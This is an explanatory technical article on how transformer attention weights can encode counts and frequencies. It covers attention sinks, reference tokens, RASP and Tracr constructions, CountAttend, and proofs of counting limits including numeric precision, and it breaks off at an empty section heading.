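# Information carried by attention weights: counting, averaging and dilution

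## How an attention head works and what its weights can say

Attention moves information from one position in a text to another inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. At each position, the network takes a weighted average of vectors from the text so far, computing new weights for every input. People who try to explain how these networks work usually treat the weights as showing where information came from and the averaged vectors as the information itself. This interpretation works well for many computations, but it is awkward when the network has to compute an amount, such as how often a word has occurred, because the size of the weights can carry the amount while the vectors stay the same from one text to the next.

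### From tokens to weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. In GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the table covers 50,257 tokens and each vector has 768 numbers. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) lists these and the model's other dimensions. Each position in the text has its own vector, which is updated at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

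Attention layers alternate with feed-forward networks, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An MLP maps the vector at each position into a wider space (four times wider in GPT-2), applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to the original size. It processes each position separately. Taylor points out that attention is the only part of the network that can move information between positions. Anything the network computes at one position about the other tokens, including how many of them are alike, therefore depends on information brought there by attention.

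An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 has 12 per layer, each working in 64 dimensions. In the usual description, the layer stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the layer's output equals the sum of the heads' individual outputs, which is why it makes sense to study a single head.

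Take a head that is updating position t. From the vector x_t it computes a query, and from the vector x_i at each visible position i it computes a key and a value. Each of these steps is a multiplication by a learned matrix (W_Q, W_K and W_V). The score z_i is the dot product of the query with the key at i, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, added the division on the suspicion that large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights:

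```
a_i = exp(z_i) / ( exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_t) )
```

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The denominator stops at t because the causal mask limits each position to itself and the positions before it. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token would have that token in its input. If the scores for all the unmasked positions are equal, attention is uniform: every weight is 1/t and the head computes a plain average.

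Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because the resulting common factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. Only the differences between scores matter. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how vision-language models count, raises or lowers attention to chosen parts of an image and notes that, because of this cancellation, the adjustment has an effect only if some tokens get it and others do not. The weights always sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it.

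### What the head writes

The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O. Since matrix multiplication is linear, one can just as well apply W_O to each value first and add afterwards. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output this way:

```
y = a_1 f(x_1) + a_2 f(x_2) + ... + a_t f(x_t)

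f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O
```

Here b_V is a constant offset, and f(x_i) is what token i would contribute if it received all the weight. (Their own model, BERT, has no causal mask, so there the sum runs over the whole text.)

Kobayashi and colleagues wanted the formula in this form because people had been inferring a head's behaviour from its weights alone. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT. The separator token, which marks where one passage ends and the next begins, got large weights, as earlier work had reported. But its transformed vectors were short, and they tended to be shortest where the weights were largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The product of weight and length was small. They took this as support for an older suggestion that BERT's heads put weight on the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. A large weight on a token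 is therefore weak evidence that the token contributes much, at least until one checks the length of its transformed vector.

### Routing and payload

Elhage and colleagues base their account of attention on the fact that the weights and the transformed inputs are separate factors in the formula. The queries and keys, which they call the QK circuit, determine how much weight each token gets. The values and the output matrix, which they call the OV circuit, determine what a token adds to the stream, given its weight. Routing and payload are plainer names for the two circuits.

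The split has testable consequences. A one-layer model without MLPs can learn phrases such as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by having a head attend from "in" or "at" to "keep" and raise the probability of a suitable next word. But the payload of "keep" is the same whichever token attends to it, so a single head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the one-layer models they trained, which is good evidence that the split describes something real about these heads.

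A standard trick is to run the model once, record all the attention weights, and then run it again using the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. The a_i are now constants, so y is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a constant matrix. This makes the head a linear function of its inputs, leaving aside the offset b_V. In a model made only of attention layers, the final prediction scores also become linear in the input tokens, if we ignore the normalisation step that rescales vectors between layers. When the weights are computed from the inputs as usual, x_i appears both inside f and inside an exponential in a quotient, so all of the head's nonlinearity comes from how it computes the weights.

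Freezing the attention weights is very useful for tracing what a model did on one prompt, but it doesn't explain how the model produced those weights. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that methods for tracing circuits of features through a model have mostly taken the observed attention pattern as given, so they explain only how features combine under that pattern. If a head carries information in its weights, a frozen analysis treats that information as a constant.

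Elhage and colleagues concede in a note that the weight on a token is strictly a function of all the visible tokens, because the softmax normalises over all of them. They add that, once the weight is settled, the effect on the output depends only on the source token. The weight's dependence on the other tokens matters little for a head that copies a name from three sentences back, but it may be what allows a head to count.

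### The first token

Many models begin every sequence with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Under the causal mask, this token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always one and it receives no information from the rest of the text, while every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes it for this reason as a natural anchor. Because the token is also the same in every sequence, its vector at each layer is constant once the model is trained, and so is the value vector each head computes from it.

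Trained models put a great deal of attention on the special first token. A token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content is called an attention sink, a name that *BOS Summary* (2026) traces to work on language models that process endless streams of text. A common explanation is that the softmax forces the weights to sum to one even when no token matches the query, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the sink as an outlet for the surplus attention. It also mentions Miller's 2023 proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator, which would let all of a head's weights approach zero together and remove the need for an outlet. Elhage and colleagues saw the behaviour in 2021 in induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and copy what came after it. When there was no earlier copy, the heads attended to the first token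 and wrote almost nothing.

The sink depends partly on the token and partly on its position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports swapping the BOS token with the sixteenth token of each text. The BOS token still drew attention in its new place, and so did whichever ordinary token now stood first. In Llama 2 7B, the sink score of the first position fell only from 0.932 to 0.918. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models without a BOS token also show first-position sinks. Sinks do not go away easily even when the model is given a substitute. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a learnable sink, which took much of the attention in some heads but left the first token dominant in others. The final design omits it.

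A reference token is a token that a head always attends to and whose value is fixed, so that its weight falls as the head selects more other tokens. If the selected tokens score as high as the reference and all others get no weight, the reference keeps 1/(1+w) of the attention, where w is the number of other tokens selected. The BOS token is the obvious candidate. *Contextual Counting* (2024) studies small transformers that count the ones in marked regions of a sequence. The part of the model that gives the answer attends only to the BOS token and to ones, and the weights depend on the number of ones through the softmax denominator. Such a head can look the same as a head with a sink. The difference is whether anything later in the network uses the size of the weight on the first token.

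### Class mass

Suppose now that the visible tokens fall into classes, such as all copies of one letter, and that for a given query every token of class c has the same score z_c and the same transformed value v_c. Let n_c be the number of tokens in the class. Each of them has the weight exp(z_c) divided by the common denominator. Adding up the n_c equal weights gives the class mass m_c, and collecting the terms of the output class by class gives the rest:

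```
m_c = n_c exp(z_c) / sum over k of n_k exp(z_k)

y   = sum over c of m_c v_c
```

The v_c are constant after training. The input affects only the masses, and for a given query it does so only through the counts.

The assumption holds exactly in a first layer without position information, where two copies of a letter have identical vectors. The model in *Contextual Counting*, for example, has no position information. In most language models the assumption is an approximation, because position shifts the scores and, in later layers, each copy of a word also carries some information from its own context. Adding up the weights over a group of tokens still makes sense in those models. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) sums the weights on the records that a language model has to count in a long text, and calls the total attention mass.

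Suppose a head attends uniformly to ten visible tokens, three of which are the letter "a". Each token gets a weight of 1/10, so the class mass of "a" is 3/10 = 0.3. The output is 0.3 v_a + 0.7 v_o, where v_o is the value that all the other tokens share. The mass rises if the "a" tokens score higher than the others. A score gap of ln 2 doubles the weight of each "a" relative to each other token, and the mass becomes 6/(6+7), or about 0.46. With a gap of 5, nearly all the weight falls on the "a" tokens, so the head is close to an ideal pointer.

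| Copies of "a" among ten tokens | Mass, equal scores | Mass, gap of ln 2 | Mass, gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.462 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.993 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.999 |

The more sharply a head selects "a", the less its class mass depends on the number of copies. A head that selects "a" perfectly writes v_a and little else, whether there is one "a" or nine. The output of a head that selects nothing does track the frequency of "a", although such a head looks useless on the routing and payload reading.

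With two classes the masses sum to one, so the output has a single degree of freedom:

```
y = v_o + m_a (v_a - v_o)

m_a / (1 - m_a) = (n_a / n_o) exp(z_a - z_o)
```

As the text changes, y moves along the straight line between two fixed vectors, and m_a is its position on that line. A later layer that measures y along the direction v_a − v_o can recover m_a if the two vectors differ. The second equation relates m_a to the text. Doubling the ratio of "a" to other tokens changes m_a by the same amount as increasing the score gap by ln 2, so m_a reliably indicates the ratio only if the gap is constant.

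Friedman and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2. The features they studied are directions in a head's output that respond when one token appears after another. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also occurs in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the response drops. To test this more generally in the first layer, they took texts that activated a feature and added one to four copies of a distracting token at the front. On average, the response weakened as they added more copies. The formula predicts this because each copy adds a term to the denominator, which lowers the attention on the token that drives the feature even though that token is still there. This average over features doesn't test whether the response falls exactly as the formula predicts.

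The statement that only the masses vary needs qualifying, because the formula groups tokens by class, while a head computes a weight for each position. Under uniform attention over ten tokens, each position has a weight of 0.1 in every text, so the list of weights doesn't show how many letters are "a". The number appears only when one adds up the weights on positions that hold an "a", and those positions differ from the rest in their value vectors. With a score gap of ln 2, the individual weights do change with the number of "a"s. Each "a" gets 2/13 of the attention when there are three of them and 2/15 when there are five. With a reference token, the changing weight is on one position whose value never changes. The same formula covers all these cases, but they should give different results when an experimenter moves weights or values from one prompt to another.

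People who build counting models have disagreed about where to find the count. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues, for counting objects in images, that the averaged vector loses the count when the attention weights sum to one, and that a model should use the weights directly. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) gives a construction in which an ordinary head does pass on the count. The matching tokens share the attention equally, so each weight is the inverse of the count, and an MLP can invert it. In the ten-token example, the vectors v_a and v_o are the same for a text with one "a" as for a text with nine, and both can be computed from the trained model before seeing either text. This raises the question of what the head transmits if those vectors are fixed in advance.

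## Constructions that turn attention weights into frequencies and counts

A head that always uses the same value vectors can still transmit the proportions in which it mixes them. Several research groups have worked out by hand how to set a transformer's weights so that these proportions equal a frequency, or so that a later layer can compute a count from them.

### Selecting and averaging

Many of these constructions are easiest to follow as short programs. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language for writing them. A RASP variable is a sequence with one entry per position. For example, `tokens` is the input, and `indices` numbers the positions from zero. Operations that work on each entry separately, such as testing whether a token is an "x", correspond to the MLPs.

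Information moves between positions only through two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares every position, as a query, with every position, as a key, and returns a table of true and false entries. `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of numbers and computes, for each query, the average of the numbers at the selected positions. With the numbers 10, 20 and 30, a query that selects only the first gets 10, one that selects the first two gets 15, and one that selects all three gets 20.

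In a transformer, the table becomes an attention pattern. Unselected tokens have strongly negative scores and selected tokens have equal, higher scores, so the softmax gives each of k selected tokens a weight of about 1/k. The routing (`select`) is therefore not fully separate from the payload (the numbers to average), because the average includes a factor of 1/k, and k depends on the text.

The simplest program of interest computes how frequent "x" has been so far:

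```
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, tokens == "x")
```

The first line selects every position up to and including the current one, so attention is uniform over the visible text. The second line averages a sequence with a 1 at every "x" and a 0 elsewhere. The result is the class mass of "x", the total weight on all its copies.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of an actual transformer. The compiled version of this program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input embeddings, one holds the 1s and 0s that mark "x", and one holds the answer. An MLP writes the marks and an attention head in the next layer averages them. Lindner and colleagues run the model on the text x, a, c, x, with a BOS token in front:

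| Position | Token | Mark | Weight on each visible token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1/4 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

The BOS token gets almost no weight here. As in any uniform average, the frequency appears only in the sum of the weights on the marked positions.

The compiled model proves that a single attention head can compute a frequency, but it is no evidence that training would find the necessary weights. The same is true of any hand-built solution. Lindner and colleagues claim only that a model could learn such weights in principle. They warn that results from compiled models may not hold for trained ones, which may use a greater variety of algorithms. Tracr's models also differ from most transformers in that each variable has its own dimensions and there is no layer normalisation, which rescales vectors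 between layers.

The outputs at positions 2 and 4 are both 1/2, although the first text contains one "x" and the second contains two, because an average preserves proportions but not totals. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* gives a general argument for this. Writing a text twice in a row doubles every count, but a layer without position information produces the same output as before. To compute the count, a model therefore also needs the length. One RASP program multiplies the frequency by the number of visible positions, which it gets from `indices`. In the example, this gives 1/2 × 2 = 1 at position 2 and 1/2 × 4 = 2 at position 4.

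### Comparing counts without knowing the length

Often a model only needs to know which of two things is more common. If o of the t visible tokens are opening brackets and c are closing brackets, two uniform averages give o/t and c/t, and their difference is

```
o/t - c/t = (o - c)/t
```

The difference has the same sign as o − c for every t, so an MLP can detect which kind of bracket is more common without using the length of the text. But for a fixed surplus, the difference shrinks as t grows, which is a problem if the network computes with limited precision. One surplus bracket among a thousand tokens makes a difference of 0.001.

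Weiss and colleagues use this comparison in a program for the language Shuffle-Dyck-2. A string belongs to the language if its round brackets balance and its curly brackets balance, and the two kinds may cross each other, as in `({)}`. Brackets of one kind balance if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point and the two numbers are equal at the end. For `({)}` the running differences are:

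| Visible text | Round brackets | Curly brackets |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| `({` | 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 |
| `({)` | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 | 1/3 − 0 = 1/3 |
| `({)}` | 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 | 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 |

An MLP marks every position where either difference is negative. In the second layer, one head averages these marks over the whole string, and another retrieves the last position's result for whether both differences are zero. The program accepts the string if the average is zero and both final differences are zero. For `)({}`, both final differences are zero, but the first position is marked, so the average is 1/4 and the program rejects the string.

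The program needs two layers and three heads in total, the same as the hand-built transformer by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) that it restates. One head in the first layer can handle all four kinds of bracket because the four averages use the same uniform weights and differ only in which tokens have a 1 in their value vector.

*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) generalised this kind of comparison into a logic. Its formulas can state that exactly x positions in a string have some property, and can put linear conditions on such numbers. For example, a formula can express that a string has as many 0s as 1s by requiring that, for some number x, exactly x positions hold a 0 and exactly x hold a 1. Other formulas can express that there are twice as many 1s as 0s, or that the 1s are in the majority.

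To translate a formula into a transformer, Chiang and colleagues set the query and key matrices to zero, which makes all scores equal. The value vector of each token has one coordinate for each property that the formula counts, with a 1 if the token has the property and a 0 if it doesn't. There is one further coordinate, which is 1 only on a special token at the start of the string. For a string of n symbols the head then outputs

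```
( x_1, x_2, ..., x_k, 1 ) / (n + 1)
```

where x_1 to x_k are the counts. The last entry, 1/(n+1), is the weight on the special token, and it is what makes it possible to compare a count with a fixed number. Take the condition that there are over two more 1s than 0s, which means that y − x − 2 is positive when x and y are the numbers of 0s and 1s. Suppose the string has three 0s and six 1s. The head outputs 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the MLP computes 0.6 − 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is positive, as it should be. The MLP never has to undo the division by ten. It multiplies the constant 2 by the same factor 1/10 that the head has already applied to the counts. This works for every length because the networks that test such conditions have no constant offsets, so scaling their input by a positive factor only scales their output.

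Chiang and colleagues also prove that any formula of the logic can be rearranged so that all the counting comes before all the comparing. A single layer of uniform attention can therefore do all the counting. The logic has no notion of order, however. For each formula there is a distance M such that swapping two symbols M positions apart never changes its truth value. Take a string of M opening brackets followed by M closing brackets, which is balanced. Swapping the first symbol with the one M places later produces a string that starts with a closing bracket and so is unbalanced, but the formula has the same truth value on both strings. No formula can therefore define balanced brackets.

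Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, use this argument to motivate a stronger logic, in which a count at position i covers only the positions up to i. In a transformer, that is the effect of the causal mask. They also give the logic the form of a programming language, C-RASP, in which the test for balanced brackets of one kind looks roughly like this:

```
opens(i)      = number of "(" up to position i
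closes(i)     = number of ")" up to position i
violation(i)  = opens(i) < closes(i)
violations(i) = number of violations up to position i
accept(i)     = violations(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)
```

The program accepts a string if the last line is true at the final position. The compiled transformer stores each count as C(i)/(i+1), because the average is over i tokens plus a BOS token. Feed-forward layers do the comparisons. The program counts violations, which depend on other counts, so it has two levels of counting and needs two transformer blocks. In general, the number of blocks is at most the number of levels.

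Yang and Chiang note that most such constructions have to deal with the division, and that earlier ones undid it with nonstandard position embeddings or nonstandard layer normalisation. Their construction uses ordinary layer normalisation and no position embeddings. It stores each number with its negative, so every vector has a mean of zero and normalising it changes only its scale. The comparisons can overwrite the stored counts, but their yes-or-no results survive to the end. The model's output can therefore be correct on questions about counts even if none of the counts remain available to later layers.

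Yang and Chiang's result also relies on fewer assumptions than a RASP program. They object that RASP assumes heads can give unselected tokens a weight of exactly zero, scores can come from arbitrary comparisons, and MLPs can compute any function. Tracr avoids some of these assumptions, but it requires a maximum length and its MLPs only approximate the functions in the program. Uniform attention needs none of them, because the softmax of equal scores is exactly uniform at every length. However, a head that attends to everything equally can't pick out a particular token. Yang and Chiang suspect that their logic can't express that a string contains two adjacent "a"s, or that two kinds of bracket are correctly nested.

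Both papers also prove a result in the opposite direction. For any transformer that computes with a fixed number of bits and has no position encodings, some formula in Yang and Chiang's logic accepts the same strings. This applies to trained models as well as hand-designed ones, provided that they fit the assumptions. The result covers only which strings a model accepts, so a trained model could accept the same strings as a C-RASP program without having any head that attends uniformly.

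### The weight on a reference token

In all of these programs, the counted tokens have a distinctive mark in their value vectors. A head can also count tokens whose values are all alike if it attends to one additional token with a different value. RASP's `selector_width` operation does this, returning the number of positions that each query selects. Weiss and colleagues build it from `select` and `aggregate`. The head selects the positions to be counted and also always selects the BOS token. The BOS token has the value 1, and all other tokens have the value 0.

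The head's output x is the weight on the BOS token, which is 1/(1+w) if the head selects w other tokens with the same score. An MLP then recovers the width w as 1/x − 1. Tracr compiles `selector_width` directly into an attention layer and an MLP layer like these.

| Selected tokens w | Head output x = 1/(1+w) | MLP output 1/x − 1 | Fall in x if the head selects one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
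| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.0323 | 30 | 0.0010 |

The BOS token contributes a 1 and everything else contributes a 0 whether w is 3 or 30, so the whole answer lies in how the softmax has divided up the weight. The numbers 1 and 0 are a convenience. Any two different vectors will do. With v_r for the reference token and v_s for the selected tokens, the output is

```
y = v_s + (v_r - v_s) / (1 + w)
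```

The last column of the table shows the code's main weakness, that large counts lie close together. The MLP has to magnify differences of a thousandth into whole numbers, and the proofs about the limits of counting address how large it must be to do so.

The scores matter as well. If the selected tokens score higher than the reference token by a gap g, and all other tokens get no weight, the reference token keeps

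```
x = 1 / (1 + w exp(g))
```

Tracr uses the BOS token in two ways that differ only in g. For `selector_width`, the BOS token scores the same as a selected token, so g is 0. For ordinary averages such as `frac_prevs`, the BOS token serves as a default, because RASP allows a query to select nothing, which is impossible under a softmax. The compiler gives the BOS token a score halfway between those of selected and unselected tokens and then multiplies all scores by 100. This makes g 50, and exp(50) is about 5 × 10²¹. If the head selects nothing, the BOS token gets all the weight. If it selects even one token, the BOS token gets practically none, whether w is 1 or 30.

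Lindner and colleagues note that trained models sometimes show similar default behaviour. A first token that absorbs attention when nothing matches is the attention sink again. In the formula, a pure default and a good counter differ only in their scores. If selected tokens score 5 higher than the reference token, for instance, the reference token has a weight of 0.0067 for one selected token and 0.0022 for three, so its weight still depends on the count, but the values are very small.

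Without a BOS token, counting requires a second attention head. If a model has to output how often each letter of "hello" occurs, Weiss and colleagues use the first position, here the "h", as the reference token. An "l" selects both "l"s and the "h", so the "h" has a weight of 1/3 and the MLP computes the correct count, 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2. The "h" selects only one position, because the reference token is also the match. Its weight is 1, so the MLP would compute 0, which is one too few. The second head therefore checks whether the query would have selected the first position anyway, and the program adds one if so.

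Weiss and colleagues suggest from this that the separator tokens in BERT may do more than take up attention when there is nothing useful to collect. A separator provides a fixed signal from a neutral position, and a model can compute how many positions a head attends to from how diluted that signal is. They base this suggestion on their programs, which need fewer heads when a neutral token is available, and not on observing a head in BERT that counts this way. However, a small transformer that they trained on the histogram task with a BOS token learned a similar attention pattern.

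Separators in BERT could still serve as reference tokens even though Kobayashi and colleagues found that their transformed vectors are short. If v_r is zero, the output is v_s multiplied by w/(1+w), which is 0.5 for one selected token, 0.75 for three and 0.97 for thirty. The reference token then adds nothing to the sum, but the length of the output still increases with the count. Testing whether BERT uses separators this way would require checking whether later layers respond to that length.

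Once an MLP has turned a weight into a number, that number can determine where a later head attends. Weiss and colleagues sort a sequence this way. For each token, their construction counts the smaller tokens, which gives the token's place in the sorted order, and a second head moves it there. For the sequence 3, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the 3 goes to the end and the 1 to the front.

The double-histogram task requires two successive counts to find, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. In the string `aaabbccdef`, the answer for "b" is 2, because "b" and "c" both occur twice. In the first layer, one head counts the copies of each token and another marks each token's first occurrence. In the second layer, each token selects the marked positions whose count equals its own, and the head counts the selected positions.

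| Token | Weight on BOS, first layer | Copies | Weight on BOS, second layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b, c | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| d, e, f | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 3 |

The first layer encodes an amount in its attention weights, and this amount determines which positions the second layer selects. A trace with frozen attention weights would therefore not explain why "b" selects "c" in the second layer.

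### The weight a token gives itself

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* considers a narrower task, in which the model must count how often the last token of a text occurs in it, including the last occurrence. The paper's construction, CountAttend, needs no separate reference token because the last token always matches itself and can serve as the reference.

In this construction, the query and key matrices give a score of T to every token that matches the last token, including itself, and a score of 0 to every other token. If T is large, the softmax divides nearly all the weight among the c matching tokens, so each gets about 1/c. The position embedding gives the value vectors a coordinate that is 1 at the last position and 0 at all others. The head's output in that coordinate is the weight that the last token gives itself, 1/c, and an MLP inverts it to get c.

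In the text `aabbaccda`, the last token is the fourth "a" out of nine tokens, so it gives itself a weight of about 0.25. The weight is a little smaller in practice because the other letters keep a small share. Writing a for the last token's weight on itself, and n for the length of the text, the softmax gives

```
1/a = c + (n - c) exp(-T)
```

With T = 5, the MLP in this example would have to round an inverse of 4.03 to 4, which is easy. But for four copies in a text of a thousand tokens, the same T gives an inverse of 10.7, far from the correct count of 4. Raising T to 10 brings the inverse back to 4.05. The score gap has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length to keep the error small, and the paper lists this as one of the method's practical difficulties.

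CountAttend uses one head and no BOS token, whereas Weiss and colleagues need a second head when there is no BOS token. These results are consistent because the tasks differ in two ways. `selector_width` has to work for any selection, including an empty one, whereas in CountAttend the query always selects at least itself. CountAttend's tag also works for only one query position. If every token had the same tag, the average of the tagged coordinate would be 1 regardless of the count. A model that needs a count at every position, as in the histogram task, therefore can't use a single tag for all of them.

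The paper compares CountAttend with a simpler method, which it calls the histogram solution. Each token type gets its own dimension, so "a" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. A head with uniform attention averages these vectors, and an MLP looks up the entry for the last token. For `aabbaccda`, the head outputs (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9). The paper writes the histogram as a sum, but a softmax head outputs the sum divided by the length, so if texts vary in length, the model also needs the length to recover the counts.

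The methods react differently when one writes the text twice in a row:

| Quantity at the last "a" | `aabbaccda` | The same text twice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of "a"s and length | 4 of 9 | 8 of 18 |
| Frequency of "a" under uniform attention | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Histogram entries for a, b, c, d | 4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9 | 4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9 |
| Weight on a BOS token with the same score as the "a"s | 1/5 | 1/9 |
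| Weight of the last "a" on itself | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The frequency and the histogram stay the same because every token in the average has doubled. The two weights change because each belongs to a single token that doesn't double, the BOS token in one case and the tagged last token in the other. If the uniform average also included a BOS token, the frequency would change too, from 4/10 to 8/19. The BOS token's weight would fall from 1/10 to 1/19 and so indicate the length. The extra coordinate in the construction by Chiang and colleagues works this way.

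The histogram solution keeps a separate count for each token type, so a later layer can look up any count or find the most frequent token. The paper gives a one-layer construction for finding the most frequent token, with as many dimensions as there are token types. CountAttend gives only the count of the query token. But the histogram needs a dimension for every token type, and language models have far fewer dimensions than token types. GPT-2 has about 65 token types per dimension.

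With fewer dimensions than token types, the vectors can't all be orthogonal, so the counts interfere with each other. For example, three token types can be represented in a plane by vectors of length one at 120 degrees to each other, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. In a text with four "a"s, two "b"s and two "c"s, reading off the amount of "a" and multiplying by the length of the text then gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 instead of 4. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* proves that if there are at least twice as many types as dimensions, then for every choice of vectors, some texts give an error at least of the order of the square root of their length.

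CountAttend avoids this interference because its token vectors only need to differ enough for matching tokens to score higher, and the softmax enlarges the gap. The number of dimensions can therefore be as low as roughly the logarithm of the number of token types. One tagged coordinate holds the answer for any vocabulary, but the MLP that inverts its value has to grow with the longest text the model should handle.

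## Proofs of what a weighted average cannot tell

A single weighted average does not preserve totals, and adding layers does not recover them in a network with neither position information nor a causal mask. This is the simplest of several proven limits on counting with attention.

### Doubling a text

Suppose that every position can see the whole text. Writing the text twice in a row doubles the number of tokens in each class, and the factor of two cancels from the class mass:

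```
2 n_c exp(z_c) / sum over k of 2 n_k exp(z_k) = m_c
```

The attention layer therefore outputs the same vector as before for every "a" and every other token. The MLP's outputs are then also the same for both texts, so the next layer starts from the same vectors in the same proportions. The factor cancels there and in every later layer, so adding layers doesn't make the two texts distinguishable.

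*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves this in a general form. The output of such a network depends only on the proportion of each symbol, so the network gives the same output for "a" and "aa" and can't recognise the strings with an even number of "a"s. It can recognise the strings with more "a"s than "b"s, because that depends only on proportions. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with the strings `10` and `1100`, whose tokens get identical vectors at every layer.

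The argument needs every token to double, so a single BOS token is enough to break it. Take a text with three "a"s among ten tokens and another with six among twenty, put one BOS token in front of each, and let a head attend uniformly:

| Quantity | 3 of 10, plus BOS | 6 of 20, plus BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Class mass of "a" | 3/11 | 6/21 |
| Weight on BOS | 1/11 | 1/21 |
| First divided by second | 3 | 6 |

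The two class masses are nearly equal (0.273 and 0.286), but the weight on the BOS token almost halves. If the head writes the class mass and the BOS weight into separate coordinates, their ratio is the count, whatever the length of the text.

The argument also fails with a causal mask, but only from the second layer on. The last position attends to the whole text, so its first-layer output is the same for the doubled text. Earlier positions attend to only part of it. In `10`, the running frequency of 1s is 1 and then 1/2, which averages 3/4. In `1010`, it is 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, which averages 2/3. A second layer that averages the running frequencies can therefore distinguish the two strings. *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020) proves that transformers with a mask and no position encodings are Turing complete, so they can in principle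 carry out any computation.

Position encodings also help if the numbers are precise enough. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* points out that with a fixed number of bits, an encoding can take only finitely many values. Each pair of a symbol and an encoding value then acts like a symbol of a larger alphabet, and the network cannot determine how many times each of these new symbols occurs.

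### Telling neighbouring counts apart

If a head selects w tokens, one more lowers the reference token's weight of 1/(1+w) by

```
1/(w+1) - 1/(w+2) = 1 / ((w+1)(w+2))
```

For w = 100 the difference is about 0.0001. Whether a network can register such a difference depends on its number format. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, which has 128 numbers between each power of two and the next.

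The 128 counts from 128 to 255 give weights between 1/256 and 1/129, a range that also contains 128 bfloat16 numbers. But these numbers are evenly spaced and the weights are not, so some neighbouring weights round to the same number. The first such pair is 1/190 and 1/191, for counts of 189 and 190. The 256 counts from 256 to 511 share 128 numbers, an average of two counts per number. Storing the count itself would not be much better, since bfloat16 cannot represent odd numbers above 256.

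These figures assume that the selected tokens have the value 0. Any two different values work equally well in exact arithmetic, but not with rounding. If the selected tokens have the value 1 and the reference token has the value 2, the head outputs 1 + 1/(1+w). The bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so the outputs for counts of 13 and 14 already round to the same number. Rounding can also make different counts indistinguishable when the residual stream adds a small weight to a large number already there.

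Rounding can also affect the softmax denominator. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) models a network that rounds after every operation, and notes that the order of the additions can then change the result. With eight significant bits, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a denominator computed by adding 1 repeatedly stops growing there, and the weight on the reference token never falls below 1/256. With the 24 significant bits of the usual 32-bit format, the sum stops growing at 16,777,216, so computing the denominator in a more precise format than the rest of the network helps a great deal.

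### Turning a weight back into a count

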